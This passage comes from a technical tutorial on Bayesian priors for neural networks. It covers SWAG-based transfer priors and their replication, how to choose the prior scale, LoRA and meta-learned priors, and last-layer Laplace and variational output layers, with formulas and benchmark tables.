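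1. Take a network pretrained on the source task. They used ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, either with labels or with SimCLR, which needs no labels and trains the network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image.
2. Continue training on the source task for a short time, recording the weights at intervals, and fit a Gaussian to them with SWAG.
3. Discard the old output layer and multiply the covariance by $\lambda$, chosen on held-out data from the target task.
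4. Give the new output layer a zero-mean Gaussian prior with its own tuned scale, because the source task has no weights for the new classes.
5. Either optimise to find the most probable weights or sample the posterior with stochastic-gradient MCMC. They averaged the predictions of ten samples.

With $K$ recorded weight vectors $w_k$ and their average $\bar w$, the fitted covariance is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{2}\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \frac{1}{2(K-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k - \bar w)(w_k - \bar w)^\top.$$

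The diagonal part gives each weight its own variance, and the sum adds correlations along a few directions. A full covariance matrix for ResNet-50 would have about 550 trillion entries. With $K = 5$, this version needs only seven numbers per weight, including the mean.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues report that the Gaussian has to be fitted only once and that this takes a quarter of a pass through ImageNet, although the preprint of *Pre-Train Your Loss* gives a figure of about 30 passes. Fitting it also requires the source data. *On-the-Fly Fine-Tuning of Foundational Neural Network Potentials* (2025), which adapts large models of the forces between atoms, rejects the method as impractical for models that someone else has pretrained.

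### What the covariance adds

The prior mean specifies where good weights were on the source task, and the covariance specifies which changes to those weights barely worsened the fit. In the earlier two-weight model with all the data at $(1,1)$, the posterior variance was 0.01 for the sum of the weights and 2 for their difference. If that posterior becomes the prior for a new task, the new data can easily change the difference but not the sum. A prior with the same mean but equal, independent variances is equally wide in both directions.

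Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested whether the covariance learned from ImageNet suits another task. They moved the pretrained weights along its five leading directions and along ten random directions, and measured the loss on CIFAR-10 test images. The loss rose much less along the leading directions. This shows that moving the weights along those directions is fairly harmless on CIFAR-10, but not that it is useful.

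Experiments that changed the covariance give more direct evidence. On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, a prior with the learned covariance gave lower error than one with the same mean but equal variances. Error also fell as the number of correlated directions increased from zero, then levelled off after fairly few directions.

### Accuracy and calibration

The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-50 pretrained with SimCLR, calculated from the error rates in *Pre-Train Your Loss*. The column headings include the number of training images. Flowers has 102 kinds of flower, and Pets has 37 breeds of cat and dog.

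| Method | CIFAR-10, 1,000 | CIFAR-10, 50,000 | CIFAR-100, 1,000 | Flowers, 500 | Pets, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.2% | 95.6% | 54.5% | 75.9% | 63.7% |
| Ensemble of fine-tuned networks | 67.7% | 95.4% | 56.0% | 78.1% | 65.0% |
| Learned prior, optimised | 73.2% | 95.8% | 58.9% | 79.4% | 65.9% |
| Learned prior, sampled | 78.4% | 96.0% | 62.7% | 80.4% | 69.3% |
| Zero-mean prior, sampled | 55.1% | 95.6% | 49.2% | 65.0% | 54.6% |

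Ordinary fine-tuning and optimisation with the learned prior both start from the pretrained weights, so comparing them separates the effect of the prior from that of the initialisation. The prior added 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images, 2 to 4 points on the three other small datasets and 0.2 points with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Sampling instead of optimising added a further 0.2 to 5.2 points.

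The last row can't be used in the same way. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues describe it as Bayesian inference from scratch, so it differs from the row that samples with the learned prior in both its prior and its starting point. They did not report sampling with a zero-mean prior starting at the pretrained weights, which would be the closest match to BayesAdapter.

The sampled learned prior also had the best NLL on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, the zero-mean Bayesian network had a better NLL than ordinary fine-tuning despite its lower accuracy, so the fine-tuned network's confidence must have been badly calibrated. The sampled learned prior also did better in plots of accuracy against confidence for a smaller network, ResNet-18. But Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tuned the sampler's temperature between 1 and $10^{-8}$, and they don't report a comparable adjustment for ordinary fine-tuning, such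 as temperature scaling, so some of the calibration gain may come from the tuning.

After training on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a newer and harder test set, was 48% for ordinary fine-tuning, 52% for the optimised learned prior and 57% for the sampled one.

### A replication with a stronger baseline

Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024), in *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*, set out to test the method on medical images and found that ordinary fine-tuning worked much better than Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had reported. With the same architecture and pretrained weights, fine-tuning on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images reached 78% to 82% accuracy instead of about 63%. These results match or beat the original result for the sampled learned prior. Harvey and colleagues also cite an independent experiment that reached about 80%.

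They tuned every method separately for each dataset and training-set size, and repeated each setting with three random training sets. With 5 to 300 images per class, the learned priors gave no worthwhile gain on two of the five datasets, 1.5 to 3 points on two others and more than 8 points on one. A prior with equal variances around the pretrained weights did about as well as one with the learned covariance, which contradicts the original comparison. The prior also did not consistently make the training loss a better guide to the test loss, which is the mechanism Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had proposed for its benefit.

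The released code had faults too. It multiplied the diagonal part of the covariance by $\lambda$ but the correlated part by $\lambda^2$, so $\lambda = 1{,}000$ multiplied the correlated part by a million. It also applied ordinary weight decay on top of the learned prior. The prior behind the original results therefore differs somewhat from the one the paper describes.

The replication tested only optimised weights, so it does not show how much sampling with a learned prior improves on a well-tuned baseline. It also does not refute the original calibration results. For accuracy, though, a prior centred on the pretrained weights with equal variances is the sensible first choice, since it needs no source data.

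### Choosing the widening factor

On CIFAR-10, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that setting $\lambda$ too small did much more harm than setting it too large. The one-weight table has the same asymmetry. The error from an overly narrow prior grows with the difference between the tasks, while an overly wide prior at worst gives the same result as using no source data.

NLL or interval coverage is a better criterion for choosing $\lambda$ than accuracy, which could easily miss large differences in coverage. With a true target weight of 2.3, $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$ give similar errors (0.29 and 0.26), but coverage is 0% with $\lambda = 1$ and 98% with $\lambda = 10$. *Active and transfer learning with partially Bayesian neural networks* (2025), which uses weights trained on simulations as priors for experimental data, compares prior widths on error, likelihood and coverage.

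There is little agreement on a search range for the factor. *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (Harvey, Petrov and Hughes, 2025) notes that the original paper recommended values from 1 to $10^{10}$, while later work on the same datasets searched between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$. Values below 1 make the prior narrower than the source posterior, so the factor can't measure only how much two tasks differ. It probably also corrects for errors in the scale of the fitted covariance.

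They avoid the search by learning $\lambda$ during variational inference. With equal prior variances around the pretrained weights $\mu$, the best value at any point in training is

$$\lambda = s^2 + \frac{1}{F}\lVert m - \mu \rVert^2,$$

where $m$ is the posterior mean, $s$ is a posterior standard deviation shared by all weights, and $F$ is the number of pretrained weights. In other words, the prior variance equals the posterior variance plus the average squared distance that the weights have moved. Unlike MOPED, this estimates only one number from millions of weights, as empirical Bayes normally does.

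The usual variational objective gave poor results with this method because the KL term outweighed the labels. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 28.6%. Multiplying the log-likelihood by the ratio of weights to training examples raised it to 87.3%. For the prior with a learned covariance, tuning took 2.4 hours instead of 149.

For a ResNet-50 and 1,000 images, however, that multiplier is more than 20,000, so the result is a heavily tempered posterior. In a small regression example, the method matched the exact uncertainty well near the data but underestimated it further away. The method quickly produces an accurate classifier, but its uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs needs separate testing.

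The choice of pretrained network can matter more than the prior. Harvey and colleagues found that switching from self-supervised to supervised pretraining improved ordinary fine-tuning on Pets by 32.4 percentage points, possibly because ImageNet's labels include many dog breeds. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had found almost no difference between the two with ordinary fine-tuning on Pets, and had concluded that self-supervised priors transfer better.

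### Large language models

Language models are often fine-tuned with LoRA, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. A zero-mean prior on this added part is in effect a prior centred on the pretrained model. LoRA therefore makes such priors easy to use without the original training data, though the user must still choose the prior scale.

*Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) sets the prior scale before fine-tuning begins. The tests used the 2019 language model RoBERTa-large on four text-classification datasets, with 64 to 4,096 training examples and three random seeds. All methods used the same fine-tuned network and Laplace approximation, so only the prior scale differed. With 64 examples, the paper's method was the only one that improved on the pretrained model's predictions. Estimating the scale took at most 40 seconds,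 compared with 30 to 40 minutes for fine-tuning.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) uses the pretrained weights to choose the directions in which fine-tuning can change the model, and learns a posterior only for those directions. It reports better calibration and accuracy on models with up to 7 billion weights (LLaMA2-7B). Both papers study models that are small and old by late-2026 standards, so they are limited evidence about current models.

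### Priors learned from many datasets

With many related datasets, a modeller can learn how much good weights vary between tasks instead of guessing a widening factor. This is called meta-learning. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, give all the datasets one shared Gaussian prior, with a learned mean for each weight and learned correlations among the weights entering each unit. Training repeats four steps:

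1. Pick a dataset and split its labelled points into a context set and a target set.
2. Compute an approximate posterior from the context set. For each layer, an auxiliary network turns every labelled point into an artificial observation of that layer's output, and Bayesian linear regression then gives the distribution of the layer's weights.
3. Score the result by the log-probability of the target set plus the usual variational objective on the context set.
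4. Use the gradient to update both the shared prior and the auxiliary networks.

The first experiments tested whether any Gaussian prior on weights could describe realistic functions. Priors trained on 100,000 synthetic datasets for each kind of function produced draws that looked almost the same as sawtooth waves and simulated heartbeats. A prior learned from rainfall maps produced large dry areas and no negative rainfall, whereas a standard zero-mean prior produced negative values.

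Rochussen and Fortuin then compared the learned and standard priors under six inference methods, including mean-field variational inference, SWAG and HMC. They used three kinds of synthetic function and European rainfall data, with 16 test datasets for each. They learned the rainfall prior from about 7,300 maps. The test maps had no labelled points in Switzerland, so predictions there depended heavily on the prior. The learned prior almost always improved both the average error and the log-probability of the test points.

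The inference methods still differed considerably under the learned prior, so a good prior did not make up for poor inference. Cheng and colleagues found that the choice among four prior families made little difference, but those families were all generic, whereas the learned priors contain detailed information about the task.

A prior learned from only a few datasets can overfit them. Rochussen and Fortuin tested this by learning only part of the prior, starting with the first layer, and leaving the rest at standard values. One task was to predict the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish, using one dataset of males and one of females for training and a dataset of infants for testing. Learning 80% of the prior worked best, and learning all of it led to clear overfitting. With ten training datasets on mouse bone-marrow cells, learning 50% worked best. These networks had at most 96 units per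 layer, and the computation the method needs grows quickly with width, so it is not yet practical for large models.

### Priors from domain knowledge

Rules about a problem can replace source data. Sam, Pukdee and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors*, write a rule as a loss $\phi(w, x)$ that is zero when the network obeys it on input $x$. For a pendulum with friction, the loss is positive if the predicted next state has more energy than the current one. The prior is then a Gaussian approximation to

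$$p(w)\,\exp\left(-\sum_{i} \frac{\phi(w, x_i)^2}{2\tau^2}\right),$$

where the sum runs over unlabelled inputs and a smaller $\tau$ enforces the rule more strictly. Because the calculation uses no labels, it doesn't count them twice.

In a version of MNIST with misleading patches in the background, a rule against using background pixels raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.2%. A rule about when to treat low blood pressure made almost no difference to predictions for intensive-care patients. On the pendulum, with 18,000 labelled examples, the energy rule reduced violations by more than 90%, but prediction error was slightly higher than with a plain Gaussian prior.

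### Recognising a mismatched source

Target data that are improbable under the prior are one sign of a mismatch. In the one-weight example with $\lambda = 1$, the average of the four target observations has a prior standard deviation of 0.51, so an average of 3 is about two standard deviations from the expected value of 2. This is only borderline evidence of a mismatch, even though the resulting 95% interval would almost certainly be wrong. With 100 target observations, the same average would be seven standard deviations away. The check is therefore weakest for small target datasets, where the prior matters most.

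A prior learned from other tasks can be used to detect a new kind of task from very few points if the tasks differ enough. In *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning*, Park, Almecija and colleagues (2022) learned a prior from sine waves and used the likelihood of a new task's first five points to detect straight lines and parabolas, with an AUROC of 1.00. When the training tasks included both sine waves and lines, they used a mixture of two priors and detected parabolas with an AUROC of 0.99. Two sets of photographs would usually be much harder to tell apart this way.

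Another test is whether the source information improves predictions on the target task. *A Principled Approach to Bayesian Transfer Learning* (Bretherton, Bon and colleagues, 2025) recommends leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each target example from all the others. The paper studies power priors, which raise the source likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. In the one-weight model, a power of 0.1 is the same as $\lambda = 10$.

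For a neural network, the baseline is again a zero-mean prior, with training started from the same pretrained weights. If predictions keep improving as $\lambda$ grows until they match that baseline, the pretrained weights are useful as a starting point but not as a prior. Retraining for every left-out example is usually too slow for a large network, so a few larger validation splits are more practical.

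## Building a Bayesian output layer on a trained network

Once the features of a trained network are fixed, its output layer is a linear model. For regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the posterior of the output weights has an exact formula. For classification, a Gaussian approximation takes seconds to compute. The modeller needs a prior only for the output weights, but the variance of that prior still strongly affects the model's confidence on inputs unlike the training data.

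### From features to a predictive distribution

1. Remove the network's output layer, run every training input through the remaining layers and store the features. Add a constant feature of 1 to each so that the bias becomes an ordinary weight.
2. Choose the mean and variance of the prior on the output weights and, for regression, the noise variance.
3. Compute the posterior of the output weights from the stored features and the labels.
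4. For a new input, compute its features and then the mean and variance of the output.
5. For regression, add the noise variance. For classification, convert the mean and variance of each logit into probabilities.

Let $h_n$ be the feature vector of training input $n$ and $y_n$ its target. The noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and the output weights have the prior $\mathcal{N}(m_0, \tau^2 I)$. The posterior is Gaussian with

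$$S = \left(\frac{1}{\tau^2} I + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_n h_n h_n^\top\right)^{-1}, \qquad m = S\left(\frac{m_0}{\tau^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_n y_n h_n\right),$$

where $S$ is the covariance and $m$ the mean. The covariance formula is the one from the earlier two-weight example, with features in place of inputs. For a new input with features $h$, the predictive distribution is

$$y \sim \mathcal{N}\left(m^\top h,\; \sigma^2 + h^\top S h\right).$$

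The term $h^\top S h$ is the epistemic uncertainty. With 512 features, $S$ is a 512 by 512 matrix, which a laptop can invert in a fraction of a second.

### Pretrained output weights as the prior mean

The removed output layer had weights of its own, and these can serve as $m_0$. The posterior mean is then easier to interpret in an equivalent form:

$$m = m_0 + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, S \sum_n \left(y_n - m_0^\top h_n\right) h_n.$$

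The posterior mean is the pretrained weights $m_0$ plus a correction for their errors on the current data. The covariance $S$ doesn't contain $m_0$, so changing the prior mean changes the predictions but not the reported uncertainty.

For example, suppose four training points have features $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,1)$ and targets 1, 1, 3 and 3. The noise and prior variances are both 1. The table gives the results for a new input with features $(1, 5)$, far outside the range of the training data.

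| Prior mean | Posterior mean | Prediction | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | $(1.09, 1.27)$ | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| $(1, 2)$, the least-squares fit to the same four points | $(1, 2)$ | 11.0 | 9.8 |
| $(0, 3)$, from another dataset | $(0.55, 2.64)$ | 13.7 | 9.8 |

The predictions range from 7.5 to 13.7, but the uncertainty is the same for each. In the second row, the posterior mean equals the prior mean because the prior is centered on the least-squares weights, which already fit the data as well as the features allow. This uses the data twice, first to set the prior mean and then to compute the posterior.

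If the first stage used weight decay corresponding to prior variance $\tau^2$ and its training converged, the trained output weights are already the posterior mean under a zero-mean prior with the same variance, so there is no reason to use them as the prior mean $m_0$ on the same data. They are useful as $m_0$ when the data are new and the outputs mean the same thing as before. If a classifier has new classes, there are no old weights for those classes.

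### Setting the prior variance and the noise

The marginal likelihood provides a way to choose $\tau$ and $\sigma$ without validation data. For this model it is

$$\log p(D) = \log p(D \mid m) - \frac{\lVert m - m_0 \rVert^2}{2\tau^2} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log\left(1 + \tau^2 c_i\right),$$

where the $c_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\sum_n h_n h_n^\top/\sigma^2$ and measure how much information the data carry in each direction. The first term rewards fit. The second penalises a prior too narrow for the weights, and the third penalises a prior wider than necessary. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

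$$\tau^2 = \frac{\lVert m - m_0\rVert^2}{k}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{\sum_n (y_n - m^\top h_n)^2}{N - k}, \qquad k = \sum_i \frac{\tau^2 c_i}{1 + \tau^2 c_i}.$$

The number $k$ is roughly how many directions the data determine. If $k$ is 100 and the weights have a squared length of 5, the prior variance is 5/100 = 0.05. Since $k$ and $m$ depend on $\tau$ and $\sigma$, the user starts with guesses for $\tau$ and $\sigma$ and repeats the calculation until the values stop changing.

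Estimating two numbers from hundreds of weights is normal empirical Bayes, but the formula treats the features as if they had been chosen without using the labels, when the first stage may have fitted millions of weights to them. Suppose a network's typical error is 0.1 on its 1,000 training examples and 0.3 on new data. With $k = 50$, the formula gives $\sigma = 0.103$, because it corrects for 50 output directions but not for the weights fitted in the rest of the network. Nominal 95% intervals with this $\sigma$ would cover only about half of new targets. A noise estimate that is too low also makes $S$ too small, so both parts of the predictive variance are too small.

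If the prior mean was also fitted to the same data, as in the second row of the example, the formula sets $\tau$ to zero, just as happens with a pretrained-weight prior.

The simplest remedy is to choose $\tau$ and $\sigma$ by minimizing NLL on examples not used to train the features. Daxberger and colleagues describe marginal likelihood as the more principled choice for the Laplace approximation, and it saves validation data. But that advantage is doubtful when the features already fit the training set closely.

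The scaling symmetry of ReLU units also causes a problem here. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, prove that rescaling a unit's weights changes the prior variance that the Laplace marginal likelihood selects, even though the network's function stays the same. Their simplest case is the function $c\,\text{ReLU}(ax)$ with a Gaussian prior on both weights. If the data contribute one unit of information, their formula gives a prior variance of 2.4 when $a = c = 1$ and 100 when $a = 10$ and $c = 0.1$. The epistemic variance at $x = 1$ rises from 0.83 to 1.00.

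Their solution is to rescale every hidden unit to a standard balance of incoming and outgoing weights before fitting. For an output layer alone, dividing each feature by its root mean square over the training set achieves the same invariance, because any rescaling of a unit then cancels. This also makes a default such as $\tau = 1$ comparable between networks. Pretrained output weights used as $m_0$ have to be multiplied by the same root mean squares. A feature that is almost always zero needs care, since dividing by a tiny number would greatly magnify it on the rare input that activates it.

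### Classification with a last-layer Laplace approximation

With a softmax or sigmoid output, the posterior is no longer Gaussian. The last-layer Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian around the trained output weights, with a covariance given by the curvature of the loss. For two classes, with a single logit and $p_n$ the network's probability for training example $n$, the covariance is

$$S = \left(\frac{1}{\tau^2} I + \sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\, h_n h_n^\top\right)^{-1}.$$

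The factor $p_n(1-p_n)$ is 0.25 for an ambiguous example with $p_n = 0.5$, but only about 0.001 for an example with $p_n = 0.999$. So 50,000 training examples classified with 99.9% confidence carry about as much information as 200 ambiguous ones with similar features. Overfitting in classification can therefore push the posterior back towards the prior and make it too wide, whereas in regression it makes the Bayesian output layer too certain.

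With more classes, the covariance has an entry for every pair of output weights. For 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, that is over 4 trillion entries. The usual approximation is a Kronecker product, which combines one matrix over features with one over classes and needs only about 5 million entries.

A new input's logit then has mean $m^\top h$ and variance $v = h^\top S h$. Averaging the sigmoid over this Gaussian has no closed form, but the probit approximation is simple and usually close:

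$$p(y = 1 \mid x, D) \approx \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{m^\top h}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right).$$

If the mean logit is 4 and the variance is zero, the probability is 0.98. With a variance of 10, dividing by the square root, 2.22, reduces the logit to 1.80 and the probability to 0.86. A variance of 1 gives a probability of 0.97, and a variance of 100 gives 0.65.

The formula resembles temperature scaling, but its divisor differs between inputs. It can't change the predicted class in a two-class problem, because the logit keeps its sign. With several classes, each logit is divided by its own divisor before the softmax, so their order can change. For example, logits of 3 and 2 with variances of 10 and 0 become 1.35 and 2. The other common option is to sample output weights and average the softmax outputs, and Gillis and Trappenberg list last-layer Laplace under both options. Both require computing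 the features only once per input.

### Confidence far from the data

An ordinary ReLU classifier approaches 100% confidence as an input moves away from the data in a straight line. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) that a Gaussian distribution on the output weights is enough to prevent this in a two-class network. Far from the data, the features grow in proportion to the distance $r$. The mean and standard deviation of the logit therefore also grow in proportion to $r$, and their ratio approaches a constant.

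Suppose the mean is $4r$ and the variance is $10r^2$. For large $r$, the 1 under the square root becomes negligible, and the logit approaches $4/\sqrt{10\pi/8} \approx 2.02$, which gives a confidence of 0.88. With ten times the variance, the confidence approaches 0.65. In directions that the training features never cover, the posterior variance equals the prior variance, so $\tau$ directly sets the confidence far from the training data.

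The guarantee is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the first case, confidence is 0.86 at $r = 1$ and rises slightly to 0.88 as $r$ grows, so the model never becomes less certain with distance. In a direction that the data cover, the variance might be only $0.1r^2$, which makes the limiting confidence practically 1. Widening the prior hardly helps there, because the data have already fixed those weights. Kristiadi and colleagues' analysis shows that confidence falls as the prior variance grows, but generally only to a limit above one half.

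A wide prior also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. To balance the two, Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance that minimised

$$\text{validation NLL} - 0.25 \times \text{average entropy on noise images}.$$

They then tested the networks on different noise images, with pixel values multiplied by 100 for two-class networks and by 2,000 for ten-class ones. The two-class problems use the pair of classes that is hardest to tell apart. The first result column gives average confidence on familiar images, and the second gives average confidence on noise.

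| Data | Ordinary network | Last-layer Laplace | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two classes | 99.9%, 100% | 79.4%, 67.5% | 0.002 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 96.3%, 98.9% | 76.4%, 50.6% | 0.113 | 0.995 |
| MNIST, ten classes | 99.2%, 100% | 98.4%, 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.096 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 97.1%, 98.7% | 92.8%, 17.4% | 0.109 | 1.000 |

The Laplace approximation detected the noise almost perfectly in three of the four cases. It failed on ten-class MNIST, where its predictions on noise images had 99.9% confidence, although Kristiadi and colleagues describe all their Bayesian methods as performing well on these images. Their proof covers only two classes.

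The first row shows the downside of tuning for noise. Classifiers normally get well over 99% of MNIST digits right, even for a difficult pair, so an average confidence of 79% is almost certainly severe underconfidence, which the excellent AUROC does not reflect.

Inputs scaled by 2,000 are also unrealistic for photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range, although a faulty sensor or an unusual row in a table could produce values that extreme. The ten-class CIFAR-10 network's AUROC rose only from 0.958 to 0.964 on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset). The method is fast, however, and predicted the CIFAR-10 test set in 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary network and 100 or more for Laplace approximations over all layers.

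Confidence falls all the way to chance only if the variance grows faster than $r^2$. To achieve this, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds a Gaussian process that corresponds to infinitely many extra ReLU features. The process has mean zero and, for a single input, variance proportional to $r^3/3$, so it has almost no effect near the data. It also works on an already trained network. Adding $r^3/3$ to the earlier variance of $10r^2$ gives a confidence of 0.85 at $r = 10$, 0.73 at $r = 100$ and 0.59 at $r = 1{,}000$. The decline is slow unless the user gives the extra term a larger scale, which is another prior variance to choose.

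### Training the features and the output posterior together

Instead of fixing the features first, one can train them alongside the posterior of the output weights. Maximising the exact marginal likelihood would do this, but each gradient step needs the whole dataset, and flexible features can overfit the objective. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, use a variational lower bound that works with small batches and needs no sampling. For regression, with a Gaussian $\mathcal{N}(m, S)$ for the output weights, training maximises

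$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \left[\log \mathcal{N}\left(y_n \mid m^\top h_n, \sigma^2\right) - \frac{h_n^\top S h_n}{2\sigma^2}\right] - \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\mathcal{N}(m, S)\,\Vert\, p(w)\right),$$

together with weight decay on the other layers and a prior on the noise. The first term is the ordinary fit. The second penalises uncertainty at the training points, and the KL term stops $S$ from shrinking to zero. If the features are fixed, the best $m$ and $S$ are exactly the posterior given earlier. If they are not, the second term also changes the features, since the network can raise the objective by making $h_n^\top S h_n$ smaller on its training data.

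The table gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on six small regression datasets. The first method trains an ordinary network and then fits a Bayesian output layer to its fixed features. The next two train the features and the output layer together.

| Dataset | Fixed features | Joint, exact marginal likelihood | Joint, variational | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (house prices) | 2.60 | 2.90 | 2.55 | 2.48 |
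| Concrete (strength) | 3.04 | 3.09 | 3.22 | 3.04 |
| Energy (heating of buildings) | 1.44 | 0.69 | 1.37 | 0.58 |
| Power (output of a power plant) | 2.77 | 2.77 | 2.73 | 2.70 |
| Wine (quality) | 0.96 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| Yacht (resistance in water) | 5.14 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 0.35 |

Joint variational training clearly beat fixed features on Yacht and beat them by a small margin on Power, but it was worse on Concrete and Wine. On the other two datasets, the differences were within the error bars. It also wasn't consistently better than the exact marginal likelihood, so these results give only mixed support to the concern about overfitting. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Harrison and colleagues took the other methods' results from an earlier paper and were unsure how it had normalised the targets.

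For classification, the lower bound is less accurate. Leaving out the optional noise on the logits, the term for an example with label $y$ is

$$m_y^\top h - \log \sum_k \exp\left(m_k^\top h + \tfrac{1}{2} h^\top S_k h\right),$$

where $m_k$ and $S_k$ are the mean and covariance of class $k$'s weights. Suppose that two classes have mean logits of 4 and 0, each with a variance of 10, and the first class is correct. The true expected log-probability is about −0.55, but the bound gives −5.02. Training on this bound therefore penalises uncertainty at the training points much more than an exact variational objective would.

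Harrison and colleagues tested the method with a 28-layer image classifier. Each cell gives accuracy, ECE, NLL and then AUROC for detecting house numbers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.8%, 0.028, 0.183, 0.946 | 80.4%, 0.107, 0.941, 0.799 |
| Variational layer, joint training | 96.4%, 0.022, 0.160, 0.969 | 80.7%, 0.040, 0.913, 0.849 |
| Variational layer, fixed features | 96.4%, 0.024, 0.176, 0.943 | 80.7%, 0.063, 0.831, 0.843 |
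| Last-layer Laplace | 96.3%, 0.010, 0.133, 0.965 | 80.4%, 0.210, 1.048, 0.834 |
| Ensemble | 96.4%, 0.011, 0.124, 0.947 | 82.5%, 0.041, 0.674, 0.812 |

Last-layer Laplace had the best ECE and NLL of the single networks on CIFAR-10 and the worst on CIFAR-100. The added variance lowers confidence, so on CIFAR-100 it probably turned an overconfident network into an underconfident one. A different prior variance might have prevented this. Joint training gave a lower ECE than fixed features on both datasets, but a worse NLL on CIFAR-100. Neither version's NLL was as good as the ensemble's.

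The variational layer adds little computation to a network that needs training anyway, increasing the time per batch by 5.2%. Harrison and colleagues found that a standard Gaussian prior works reasonably well for classification, and for regression when the targets are normalised. For a network that is already trained, they suggest starting $m$ at its output weights, which leaves the prior unchanged.

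They also report that two optimisers, SGD with momentum and AdamW, both worked but led to different uncertainty far from the data. The optimiser would make no difference with fixed features and a fully optimised regression objective, but with joint training it is another setting that affects uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

### A closed-form filter for the output layer

The newest of these methods updates the output layer without gradients. Marković, Heins and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate*, treat the output weights as a quantity that drifts over time, much as a navigation system tracks a moving vehicle. Their method replaces the softmax during inference with a separate yes-or-no question for each class. The probability of "yes" is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function at that class's score.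 The weights start with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma = I$, and each batch of images goes through these steps:

1. Add a small number $q$, the process noise, to the variance of every output weight.
2. For each image and class, replace the score by its expected value given the label. A score of 0 becomes 0.80 if the image belongs to the class and −0.80 if it doesn't. A score of 2 becomes 2.06 or −0.37.
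3. Fit these adjusted scores by Bayesian linear regression, which gives new mean weights. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, between 32 and 256 in the experiments.
4. Update the covariance using the batch's features. The labels don't affect it, so all classes share one matrix.

For a prediction, the method divides every class score by

$$s(x) = \sqrt{1 + q\lVert h\rVert^2 + h^\top \Sigma h},$$

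and then converts the scores into class probabilities. All classes have the same divisor, so it changes the confidence but not the predicted class.

Besides tracking drift, the process noise keeps the variance from shrinking towards zero as the filter counts the same training images again on each pass. The median number of passes was as high as 686 in the experiments with fixed features. With process noise, the variance in a direction where each batch contributes information $\lambda$ settles near $\sqrt{q/\lambda}$. The result still isn't the posterior for the dataset under the stated prior, and its width depends on $q$, which Marković and colleagues tuned by validation NLL.

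The variance instead grows by $q$ at every step in a direction that the features never cover. With $q = 0.00577$, the value selected for CIFAR-10, it would rise from 1 to 59 after 10,000 steps. Confidence on unfamiliar inputs can therefore depend on the length of training as well as the initial prior.

Marković and colleagues compared the filter with an ordinary output layer plus temperature scaling and with the variational layer of Harrison and colleagues. They used fixed features from DINOv3, a family of image models trained on unlabelled images, and ran ten random seeds. With the largest DINOv3 model, the filter had the best accuracy and NLL on all five image datasets. Its biggest gain was on Stanford Cars, where it reached 92.9% accuracy and an NLL of 0.257, compared with 88.4% and 0.372 for the ordinary layer and 88.2% and 0.388 for the variational one. With the smallest model, the ordinary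 layer with temperature scaling had a better NLL than the filter on three of the five datasets.

Marković and colleagues point out that the accuracy gains must come from the mean weights, since the divisor never changes the predicted class. Better accuracy also improves NLL, so the lower NLL does not by itself show that the uncertainty estimates are better.

Out-of-distribution detection is a more direct test. The next table gives the share of out-of-distribution images that each method accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images.

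| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Temperature scaling | Variational layer | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 3.2% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 3.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 27.6% | 25.6% | 17.9% |

When a different tuning rule selected a process noise of only 0.000001, the filter's error on CIFAR-10 and house numbers tripled. This suggests that much of the advantage comes from the variance that $q$ maintains. Despite its better detection, the filter had the worst NLL of the three methods on familiar CIFAR-100 images, 0.203 compared with 0.188 for temperature scaling.

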